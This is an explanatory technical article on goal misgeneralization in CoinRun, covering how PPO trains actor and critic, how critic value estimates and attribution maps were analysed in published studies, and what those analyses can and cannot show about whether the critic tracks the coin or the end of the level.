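# Critic value estimates in CoinRun, maze and other tests of goal misgeneralization

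## Actors, critics and separated test levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and learns to produce those outcomes more often. Many standard methods train two outputs at once. The actor, or policy, gives a probability for each available action. The critic, or value head, gives a single number that predicts the future reward from the current situation.

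Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended objective, meaning whatever the training reward is given for. It requires a proxy, a feature that coincides with the reward in training but not afterwards. If a coin always lies at the end of a level, for example, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward. Demonstrations of the failure mostly describe where the actor goes. But the critic went through the same training, and its value estimates could in principle have tracked the coin even as the actor ran past it.

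### CoinRun and the moved coin

The case with the most evidence is CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, which has 16 games whose levels come from a random generator, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Every game provides a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and accepts 15 actions. In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right. The saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between are all deadly.

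Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned CoinRun into a test. During training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right end of the level (the end wall). Collecting it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave a reward. For testing, they moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. This makes a separated test level, in which the rewarded object and its proxy are in different places. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

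In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and ran their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

The agent that collected the coin in 59% of levels was pursuing it only slightly, if at all. CoinRun levels are more or less corridors, and a moved coin often lies where the character has to walk anyway. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a simple script that picks at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. Over 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be sampling noise (the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.3 points), but its cause is unknown. The team thinks the trained agent may be better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. That is plausible, but the script has none of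 those skills, so the comparison can't rule out a slight pull towards the coin as well. Even an agent that the same team retrained to go for the coin got it in only 71.70% of levels, so the top of the scale is well below 100%.

A better control tests the same agent with the coin hidden. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Averaged over 10 training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, rewards were nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible. The agent has the same skills in both conditions, so it seems to collect coins by accident.

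Langosco and colleagues also computed a baseline for an invisible coin, but got a slightly different result. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the coin and went on to the end of the level less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would. The two teams used different networks, algorithms and coin placements, any of which might explain the disagreement. It is safest to say that the coin has little influence on these actors, but may have some.

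Both teams also reduced the failure by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues spread coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training and got an agent that could handle coins anywhere, so such networks can learn the task.

On a separated level, the episode does not stop when the agent reaches the end wall, because the coin is still somewhere behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping up and down against the wall with the coin in plain view to its left. Their levels last up to 1,000 steps, so this can go on for a long time. In training, the coin sits beside the wall and touching the coin ends the episode. On a separated level, the critic therefore has to estimate the value of an image that is new to the network, the end wall with no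 coin next to it.

### How PPO trains the two outputs

The agents of Langosco and colleagues learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published two years before Procgen. To follow it one needs a definition of what the critic is meant to estimate. The target is the on-policy value of a state, the discounted reward that the agent's own policy would in fact collect from there:

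V(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the policy's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. On-policy value depends on the reward the agent's own policy would collect, not the reward a perfect player could get. If an agent stands beside a coin but is certain to run past it and never come back, the on-policy value of that state is zero, even if the coin would be easy to take.

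A round of PPO, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set it out, begins with the actor playing many copies of the game in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The critic then outputs a value estimate for each recorded image, and for every step the program computes the one-step error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The error compares the old forecast with the reward just received plus the new forecast. Suppose the critic outputs 7 in front of a saw and 8 once the character has jumped over it. No reward has arrived, but the error is 0.999 × 8 − 7, or about +0.99: the jump went better than the forecast. If the character lands on the saw instead, the episode is over, no further reward can come, and the error is −7.

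A single one-step error leans heavily on the critic's next forecast. PPO therefore usually adds up several of them, in a scheme known as generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

Â₀ = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The result is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The parameter λ ranges from 0, where only the first error remains, to 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is the discounted reward received minus the critic's original prediction. Values below 1 reduce noise but let the critic's mistakes affect the estimate. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also notes that the estimate may be biased when the critic is approximate.

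Next comes the actor. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, the program maximises the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

with ε = 0.2, which removes any gain from pushing a probability more than 20% away from its old value in the direction that the advantage favours. The critic learns from the same batch: a squared-error term pulls each value estimate towards a target that the program builds from the recorded rewards. When actor and critic share parameters, one combined loss trains both. Then the actor plays again and the round repeats.

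The critic influences the actor during training more than one might guess. With the CoinRun settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, each further step multiplies the weight of an error in the advantage estimate by about 0.949. An error 20 steps later counts for about a third, and one 100 steps later for about half of one per cent. When the coin is 100 steps away, its reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the advantage, and the actor learns mainly from the rise and fall of the critic's forecasts along the way. A critic whose output climbed near the end wall would, in effect, have rewarded steps toward the wall.

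The critic stops influencing the actor after training. At test time, the program passes each image through the network and draws an action from the actor's probabilities, so deleting the critic would not change the agent's moves. The critic can therefore output a high value beside the coin while the actor runs past it, without any malfunction. To learn what the critic outputs on a separated test level, researchers have to record its value estimates deliberately.

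### The agents of 2022

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues had found that Procgen agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the agents' behaviour when the coin moves.

The actor and critic share a trunk, a stack of convolutional layers that turns the image into features. Neither output feeds into the other, but training either the actor or the critic changes the features that both use.

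The network has no memory and receives one frame at a time. An earlier release of CoinRun drew the character's velocity on the image, but the Procgen version does not. A character rising towards a ledge and one falling into a chasm can therefore produce identical frames, and the critic has to give both the same value. Some of the scatter in its value estimates must come from this. Without memory, the network also has no information about a coin that has left the frame.

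The agents also trained with reward normalization. Their code builds on Lee's *train procgen pytorch* (2020), which closely follows OpenAI's own implementation, and code in that tradition divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. One team's notes from a contest on these games, *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition*, describe reward normalization as the implementation detail that mattered most and the only one of several borrowed tricks that the team kept. Because of this scaling, the coin did not enter training as a reward of 10, and the critic's raw estimates are on a scale specific to the run. Estimates for two images can still be compared within one trained network, but a raw estimate can be compared with the game's 10 points only after the scaling is undone.

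### What distance is worth

In the game's own points, without the scaling, a coin that the agent is certain to collect in 150 steps is now worth 10 × 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 8.6. At 10 steps it is worth about 9.9. The 140 steps in between may well be most of a level, but they add only 1.3 points, so distance alone changes the value very little.

Danger affects the value much more than distance does. If the chance of surviving to the coin is p and the coin is n steps away, the value is roughly p × 10 × 0.999ⁿ. A 10% risk of dying on the way lowers the value as much as about 105 additional steps. An agent 150 steps from the coin with a 70% chance of reaching it should have a value of about 6.0, which should rise towards 10 as the agent gets past the saws and chasms.

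On ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, a critic whose value estimate rises steeply towards the end may be correct. The rise alone doesn't show that the critic is responding to the end of the level rather than to the coin. The same rise would be an error on a separated level if the coin were already behind the agent.

### Four critics

Four hypothetical critics behave roughly alike on training levels. Each is then run on a separated level, where the agent sees a coin in the middle, passes it without touching it, and reaches an end wall with no coin.

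| Kind of critic | Coin visible mid-level | Coin passed and out of the picture | At the end wall, no coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the coin | Higher than for the same view without a coin | Falls back | Low |
| Tracks the end of the level | The same as for the view without a coin | Rises as the end comes nearer | Highest of all |
| Correctly forecasts the agent's own collection | About 10 times the chance that the agent will touch this coin | About 0 | About 0 |
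| Unreliable on new images | Unpredictable | An ordinary mid-level value | Unpredictable |

The middle column is less useful than it looks. With the coin out of the picture, the image is an ordinary stretch of CoinRun, and in training such a stretch always meant that a coin lay ahead. A network without memory has no way to output anything but its usual mid-level value there. Even the coin-tracking critic can only fall back to that usual value, not to zero, and the correct forecast of about 0 is out of reach for these agents altogether. A high reading after the agent has passed the coin is wrong, but it says next to nothing about which of the four critics one is looking at. (The network of Shah and colleagues has a memory, so there the column could in principle be informative.)

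That leaves the first and last columns. At the end wall, the critic that tracks the end gives a different value from both the critic that tracks the coin and the correct forecast. Mid-level, if the agent touches moved coins about 59% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, the correct forecast should be near 5.9 for an average coin and far lower for a coin on a high ledge. That may be less than the usual value of the same view without a coin, because in training there was still a coin at the end when none was in view. A correct forecast might therefore fall when a coin comes into view. The critic could not have learned this from the original training, which included no coins that the agent was going to miss.

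The unreliable critic is hard to identify because its value estimates can resemble those of any of the others. Coins in mid-level and end walls without coins are both new to the critic, and a high estimate on a new image may reflect a learned association or an accident of the network's weights. One image or episode is not enough to distinguish these, but averaging over many images helps, as does testing several independently trained networks.

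The table also shows why it can be misleading to say that the critic anticipated reward which the policy then failed to collect. This can describe two different events. In one, the value estimate rises when a coin comes into view and drops after the actor runs past it. The critic would then have learned something about the intended objective that the actor's behaviour does not show. In the other, the estimate does not respond to the coin but rises as the actor approaches the end wall. The predicted reward again fails to arrive, but the critic predicted it at the wall, where there is no coin, so the critic has learned a proxy, as the actor has.

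In both events the critic's forecast exceeds the reward the agent collects, so a gap between the two does not show which event occurred. The one-step error does not always reveal the mistake either. In the first event, the error turns sharply negative when the coin drops out of sight. In the second, the agent can stand at the wall for hundreds of steps while the critic keeps outputting 10, and the error at each step is only 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01. Telling the two events apart requires a comparison that varies the coin and the place in the level separately, as Langosco and colleagues did with 950 images.

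## What drove the critic in ordinary CoinRun levels

Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun critic in detail in *Understanding RL Vision*. The coin was in its usual place at the far right in all their levels. They wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered the value estimate, and whether those objects could explain the agent's mistakes.

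Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. The agent played the original CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, the velocity markings are two small squares in the top left corner of the image, and their shades of grey show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The agent's network had five convolutional layers followed by dense layers, the last of which produced one number for the value estimate and nine for the actions.

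The team reported that the agent failed about 1 level in 200, though their breakdown of a test on 10,000 levels adds up to 0.73%, or about 1 in 140. Many of the failures they examined came from the network's lack of memory. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. With the buzzsaw hidden, the character drifted too far to the right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

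### The estimate as a probability

Because the coin is the only source of reward, dividing the value by the coin's fixed reward gives

V(s) = E[γᵀ · C]

where C is 1 if the agent collects the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and T is the number of steps until it does. Without the discount factor, this would be the plain probability of collecting the coin. With it, V is a discounted probability, and Hilton and colleagues report it as a percentage.

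Because of discounting, the critic's value at the start of a level can be well below the probability of success. Cobbe and colleagues chose γ = 0.999 because an optimal agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to solve a level. With this discount, an agent that is certain to succeed should have a value of about 95% at the start of a 50-step level, but only about 61% at the start of a 500-step one. A value of 61% may therefore reflect only the length of the level, not any danger in it.

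Hilton and colleagues describe the value as the discounted chance of completing the level. On their levels this is the same as the discounted chance of collecting the coin, because the agent completes a level by collecting the coin.

### Tracing the estimate to objects

To find out what influenced the critic's value estimate, the team used integrated gradients, an attribution method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). They applied it to the third convolutional layer because they found the other layers much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers, called activations, that correspond to positions in the image. A large activation means that the pattern the channel detects is present at that position.

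The method treats the network as two parts. The lower part turns an image x into activations A(x), and the upper part, F, turns those activations into a value estimate, so V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution would multiply each activation by the slope of F at that point, which is the rate at which the estimate changes with that activation. This attribution is wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose a channel adds 5 percentage points to the estimate as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and nothing more after that. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the simple attribution is zero too, even though the channel contributed 5 points.

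Integrated gradients avoids this by starting with every activation at zero, raising all of them together to their actual levels, and averaging the slopes along the way:

attribution = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Each activation is multiplied separately. The team approximated the integral with ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this image and the output for an all-zero layer. This property is called completeness.

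That still leaves a number for every channel at every position, which is too much to look at, so the team grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play, computed the attributions, and arranged them in a matrix M with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. The factorization approximates M as a product WH, where W and H have no negative entries and H has only a few rows. Each row of H is a weighted group of channels that tend to receive attribution together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. Since attributions can be negative, the team separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them before factorizing.

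Most of the groups were close to a single channel. The researchers labeled each group by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. A version with four groups had one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or enemies moving right. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

The coin detector also responded to the horizontal speed square when the square was white, which happens when the character runs right at full speed. The team found almost no strong responses in the left half of the view, because coins never appeared there. The view is centred on the character, and in training the coin was always ahead. A coin to the character's left is therefore a new kind of image for this critic.

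### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The team also searched for errors in the critic by computing advantages during play, using Schulman and colleagues' weighted sum of one-step errors, and looking at moments when the advantage was unusually high or low. At such moments, either something unexpected happened in the game or the critic's forecast was wrong.

In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector, and the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. For an agent that is sure to succeed, 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away and 98% to one about 20 steps away, so the shape had the same effect as moving the coin about 30 steps closer.

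If the estimate was 95% again in the next frame, the one-step error going into the bad frame is 0.999 × 98 − 95, or about +2.9, and the error coming out of it is 0.999 × 95 − 98, or about −3.1. These nearly cancel in the advantage for the preceding step. The advantage for the bad frame itself includes only the second error, so the search would have caught the frame because the action taken there looked unusually poor, although nothing was wrong with it.

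In the other case, the estimate instead fell from 94% to 85% for one step when the character, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution fell on the character. A drop of that size is equivalent to an added death risk of nearly 10%. Attribution was also least tidy in this frame. Most of the groups had large positive and negative parts at once, and much of the attribution lay outside all of them. The team had no good explanation for this.

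Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The false coin is the only published moment in this study when something resembling a coin raised the critic's value estimate with no coin there. The yellow-brown shape was next to a wall, as the real coin was in training, so the critic may have been responding to a coin beside a wall rather than to a coin anywhere.

This kind of search also finds only abrupt errors. On ordinary levels, a critic that responded to the end wall and ignored the coin would produce no suspicious advantages, because the wall and the coin both come into view at the end of the level and the reward follows.

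### Removing a detector

Attribution maps are easy to over-read, and Hilton and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network. If v is the direction in the 32 channels that corresponds to a detector, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The team built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the detector's signal. Because the detectors were nearly single channels, this was close to disconnecting one channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

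| Network and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deaths from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold after the first edit, while other deaths hardly changed. The second edit's effect was a little less specific, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies in CoinRun can turn around. These results are good evidence that the labels are right and that the network uses these detectors to avoid hazards.

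The edit was incomplete, as the last row of the table shows. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the detector produced only about 39% of the increase in deaths that making the buzzsaws invisible did. Further attempts reached around 50% at most before they damaged the agent's other abilities. The network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and may have other ways of detecting coins too.

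The edits are limited evidence about the critic, because the team measured their effect by counting deaths, which depend on what the actor does. The team found the detectors through the value output, but editing them could also affect the actor because both outputs depend on the same layer. The published results give failure rates for the edited networks but don't compare their value estimates.

The team also did not publish an edit that removed the coin detector. Failure rates would have been a poor way to judge such an edit, because on an ordinary level an agent that dodges the hazards and keeps going right will run into the coin at the end whether or not its network detects coins. Measuring how far the value estimate fell near the coin after the edit would have been more useful, though the result would have applied only to coins beside the end wall.

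### The critic that seemed to count steps

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could find recognisable detectors only because the training levels were so varied. To test this, they trained more agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. The 100-level agents completed more than 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. With 100,000 levels, the gap nearly disappeared.

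The value estimate of a critic trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through the level, as if it tracked the number of steps left. The detectors behind the estimate responded mostly to irrelevant background objects. The network had probably memorised the levels and used the scenery to work out how far along it was. This predicts reward very well for an agent that never dies, because the correct value grows by about 0.1% with each step. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related pattern across Procgen agents, in which those trained on fewer levels had lower value error but played worse on new levels.

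Two researchers also judged whether each network's detectors made sense. On average, they accepted 20% of the detectors in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. These figures are rough because individual scores for the 100-level agents ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%, and the judges could partly guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curve. The team called the results "primarily illustrative".

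The 100-level critic is still a warning, because its value estimates could be accurate on training levels without depending on the coin. Training on more levels makes memorising the scenery useless, but the coin still appears beside the end wall.

### Why coin attribution in training isn't enough

The main agent's critic gave the coin positive attribution, but this doesn't quite rule out a critic that responds only to the wall. Hilton and colleagues pointed to the difficulty when they tried to explain why some attributions had the wrong sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could get the same result in training by adding 1 point for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

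In that example the attributions would at least differ. They need not. Let c be the strength of the coin detector and w the strength of a wall detector, each going from 0 to 1, and consider three made-up rules for the points that they add to the estimate:

| Points added | Attribution to coin and wall, both present | Coin without the wall | Wall without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + w | +1 and +1 | +1 | +1 |
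| 2cw | +1 and +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2w + 3cw(c − w) | +1 and +1 | 0 | +2 |

All three rules give 2 points at the end of an ordinary level, and integrated gradients splits them equally in each case. But under the second rule, a coin in the middle of the level adds nothing, and under the third, removing the coin from the end of the level wouldn't change the estimate. The third rule is contrived, but a network that had learned to respond to a coin beside a wall would follow the second.

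Integrated gradients cannot distinguish between the rules because it raises all activations together. The coin and the wall fade in at the same rate, so the method never evaluates the network with only one of them present.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this. The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and a condition called linearity, under which the attributions are correct for models that only add up separate effects. Integrated gradients satisfies both. In any reasonably flexible class of models, some pairs of models have identical attributions but respond in completely different ways when a feature changes. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that more of the feature would raise the output.

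This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that the coin attribution in CoinRun was misleading. The buzzsaw edits are a reason to think these attributions were often sensible. But buzzsaws appeared throughout the training levels, with and without walls nearby, so the network had to learn to handle them in many contexts, which it never had to do for the coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of choosing a specific change and running the model many times with and without it. For this critic, the relevant change is the coin's position, and Langosco and colleagues applied the same attribution tools to levels where the coin had been moved.

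## The same analysis after the coin was moved

In June 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described the moved-coin test in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Four of its five authors also worked on the later paper by Langosco and colleagues. The post includes the earliest examination of a critic on test levels where the coin had been moved.

The team had noticed that their own agent ran straight past coins, even though the coin had positive attribution in *Understanding RL Vision* and so seemed to raise the critic's value estimate. Either the moved coin raised the critic's value estimate without affecting the actor, or it affected neither.

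The puzzle could also have come from comparing two different agents. Hilton and colleagues' agent had a different network and ten times as much training, so perhaps it had learned to go for the coin. Koch and colleagues checked this by running the released agent on their moved-coin levels. Like their own agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, unless it bumped into the coin by accident. The post gives no collection rate for this check, but the result makes it unlikely that a difference between the agents explains the puzzle.

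### Attribution, features and one value trace

Koch and colleagues first applied the released attribution tools to levels with a moved coin. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. They illustrated this with an example image but did not count how often it happened, so it is unclear how common exceptions were.

The researchers then repeated the search for detectors on episodes with moved coins. On ordinary levels, they had found one feature (a weighted group of channels) that clearly detected coins. On the moved-coin levels, several features had many coins among their example patches, but some combined coins with buzzsaws, others combined coins with coloured ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The researchers called the results "somewhat inconclusive". The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell how.

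These two results are hard to reconcile, since coins lost their attribution but appeared in more features than before. The early layers may still have responded to coins, but the critic gave that response little weight away from the end wall. Or the network may never have detected coins as such. Hilton and colleagues suspected that their network recognised objects by small configurations of pixels. In one image, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for over 80% of the total attribution, ignoring sign. A detector that relies on so few pixels might well respond differently to a coin in front of a saw than to one in front of a wall.

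Koch and colleagues considered their last analysis the clearest. They recorded the value estimate throughout one test episode and matched the graph to frames from the game. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far-right wall. They concluded that the critic, like the actor, had learned to favour the proxy over the coin.

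### Hilton's comments

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, had helped the team with the tools, and he commented under Koch and colleagues' post. He had no doubt that the agent was heading for the end of the level, not the coin. His comments were about the attribution and feature analyses, and nobody replied to them there.

He pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, which has two speed squares in the corner of the image, while the test levels came from the Procgen version, which has none. The test images therefore differed from the training images in at least one way besides the coin's position.

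The missing squares could matter quite a lot, because the original coin detector also responded to the horizontal speed square when it was white. Without the squares, the network receives ordinary scenery in that corner, and a dark patch there might have the same effect as a black square, which stood for running left at full speed. The agent still reached the end of Procgen levels, so the missing squares can't have disrupted the network completely, but they could still have affected the value estimates or the attributions.

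A simple control would be to run the released network on Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place. If the coin has no attribution there either, moving the coin didn't remove the attribution. Hilton also said that his team had released weights for both versions of the game, so one could repeat the whole analysis with a network trained on the Procgen version.

Langosco and colleagues did part of this in 2022. They trained and tested their own agent on the Procgen version, and made attribution maps from the gradient, the rate at which the value estimate changes with each pixel. On both ordinary and moved-coin levels, the end wall had large attribution and the coin only occasionally did. The version mismatch therefore can't be the whole reason the wall seemed to matter more than the coin. It could still be why the coin lost its attribution in 2021, because the 2022 paper does not include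 the control with the released network.

The gradient maps are also a rather weak test of the coin's influence. Unlike integrated gradients, a plain gradient can be close to zero for a coin that the network has fully detected. Langosco and colleagues scaled each map by its own largest value, which makes a coin look faint whenever the wall next to it has a strong effect. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

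Hilton's next concern was that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features, which are the most important directions in the network's activations, and to compute the attributions. The factorization keeps only a few directions and favours those with strong attribution. It usually minimises squared error, so if a coin's attribution falls to a quarter of its former size, leaving the coin out adds only a sixteenth as much error. The factorization could therefore omit a coin direction that still contributes to the value estimate.

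He suggested finding the directions on ordinary levels, keeping them fixed, and computing attributions on the moved-coin levels. Another commenter doubted that the new features could be evidence against the original ones, because the two sets came from different levels.

Langosco and colleagues did not run Hilton's version of the analysis in their paper. Their gradient maps avoid the problem because a map of pixels requires no choice of directions. The coin appeared in some of these maps, which mildly supports the idea that its influence in 2021 was too weak for the factorization to detect, rather than absent. But the maps came from another network, so they can't show whether this is true of the released one.

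Even if the coin's attribution did fall, the cause could be a smaller activation or a smaller average slope, because each attribution is the product of the two. Suppose a coin contributes 2 percentage points beside the end wall and 0.5 in the middle of a level. The coin detector might respond a quarter as strongly there, or it might respond just as strongly while the later layers give it a quarter of the weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

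If the early layers fail to detect a coin away from the wall, a flat value estimate reveals little about how the critic would treat a coin that the network did detect. Weak detection would also help explain why the actor ignores the coin, since the actor and critic share those layers. But if these layers detect the coin as well as before, then the later layers have learned to treat a coin without a wall as a poor sign of reward.

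To find out, one could record the coin detector's activation for coins at the end of the level and for coins in the middle. One could also copy the strong activation from an ordinary image into the same network's run on a moved-coin image and see whether the value estimate rises. The later gradient maps cannot separate the two explanations because each pixel's gradient combines the detector's sensitivity with the weight later layers give the detector. Comparing value estimates with and without a coin, as Langosco and colleagues also did, doesn't separate them either.

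Finally, Hilton warned that the example patches that activate a feature most strongly can give a misleading impression of what it usually responds to. For example, a feature's activation might be 5 for a buzzsaw alone, 1 for a coin alone, and 6 for the two together. If the episodes include enough buzzsaws with coins beside them, every top example will contain a coin, even though the feature mostly detects buzzsaws.

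In an example Hilton gave from his own work, all the patches for one feature contained buzzsaws, so it looked like a buzzsaw detector, but during play it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The "coins and buzzsaws" and "coins and coloured ground" features in the 2021 post could have a similar explanation.

Erasing the coin from the patches and measuring how far the activation falls would show how much the coin contributes. Looking at patches with moderate activations as well as the most extreme ones would also show this. Langosco and colleagues' paper relies on gradient maps and value estimates instead of features, so its results neither strengthen nor weaken this objection.

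Later CoinRun experiments don't help much with any of these questions. Shah and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues reported their agents' behavior and scores, which can't show how a critic responds to a coin. Armstrong and colleagues' retrained agent would still be a useful comparison. It goes back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stays stuck at the wall, so its network must be able to detect a moved coin. If the attribution tools failed to highlight the coin in that network too, the problem would probably be with the tools.

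### What one episode can establish

The value trace avoids most of Hilton's objections because it is the critic's output and doesn't depend on a choice of features or examples. His objection about mismatched versions may still apply, since Koch and colleagues did not specify whether the trace came from their own network or the released one.

In this episode, the critic's estimate jumps at an end wall with no coin in view. That one case is enough to disprove that the critic gives high values only when it detects a coin, or only when it detects a coin and a wall together (the rule 2cw in the earlier table). Its much smaller reaction to a bare coin counts against the rule c + w, which adds equal value for the coin and the wall. No attribution map from ordinary levels could have provided this information.

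The coin's effect on the value estimate is much harder to judge from the graph. As the character runs, the coin comes into view along with new platforms, saws and enemies, any of which can change the estimate. A saw appearing at the same moment could mask a real reaction to the coin, and a small rise near the coin might only mean that the character had just cleared a chasm. That is presumably why the team called a reaction to the coin plausible but not certain.

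The rise in value near the wall has a similar problem. By then most of the hazards are behind the character, so even a critic that responded only to danger would give a higher value. That could explain a gradual climb, but it would not easily explain a sharp jump as the wall comes into view.

The episode may also not be typical. A single randomly chosen episode that shows the pattern gives reasonable confidence only that the pattern occurs in at least 5% of episodes, because a rarer pattern would show up less than one time in 20. Authors don't usually choose illustrations at random, which makes the evidence weaker still. Networks trained in the same way can also differ. In a simplified maze game, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that retraining with a different random seed could change which feature an agent preferred.

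A commenter asked whether the team had tried this with several episodes. More episodes would have shown how common the pattern was, but the last hazards would still have come before the wall in every one, so averaging wouldn't have separated the effect of the wall from the effect of being past the hazards. A cleaner test for the coin is to erase it from a single frame and run the critic again, so that nothing else in the image changes.

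## Value estimates with and without a visible coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using 950 images instead of one frame. They ran their critic on images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the value estimates in each group. Their bar chart shows the averages with and without a coin for four stages: the beginning, middle and end of the level, and "after end". The last is the area beyond the end wall, which an agent can reach only if it can pass through the wall.

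The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The team published the averages as bars without printed values, so the exact size of the increase is hard to determine.

Each bar has a 95% confidence interval, which the team calculated by bootstrapping. Given 100 value estimates, for example, a bootstrap program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and takes the average. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The interval shows how much the average might change with another batch of similar images, but not how much it might change with another trained network.

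The bars allow a comparison that attribution on ordinary levels could not. If the critic followed the made-up rule c + w, where the coin and the wall add equal amounts, removing the coin from the end of the level should halve the boost that the two give together. If it followed the rule 2cw, where it responds only to a coin beside a wall, removing the coin should remove the boost. The chart shows neither result, and the critic behaves more as if the wall, or something else at the end of the level, provided the whole boost.

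In the conference paper, the team called this a robustness failure in the critic, which means only that the critic goes wrong on new levels. In a later revision of their preprint, first titled *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), they went further and concluded that the critic assigns high value to the proxy instead of the intended objective. Only one bar in the chart can support this stronger claim.

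### Which stage reveals an error

A critic that ignores a coin in the middle of a level isn't clearly wrong, because the agent mostly ignores the coin too. Suppose the agent is halfway through a separated level and a coin comes into view ahead. If the agent collects moved coins as often as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, a correct forecast would be very roughly 5.9 of the coin's 10 points.

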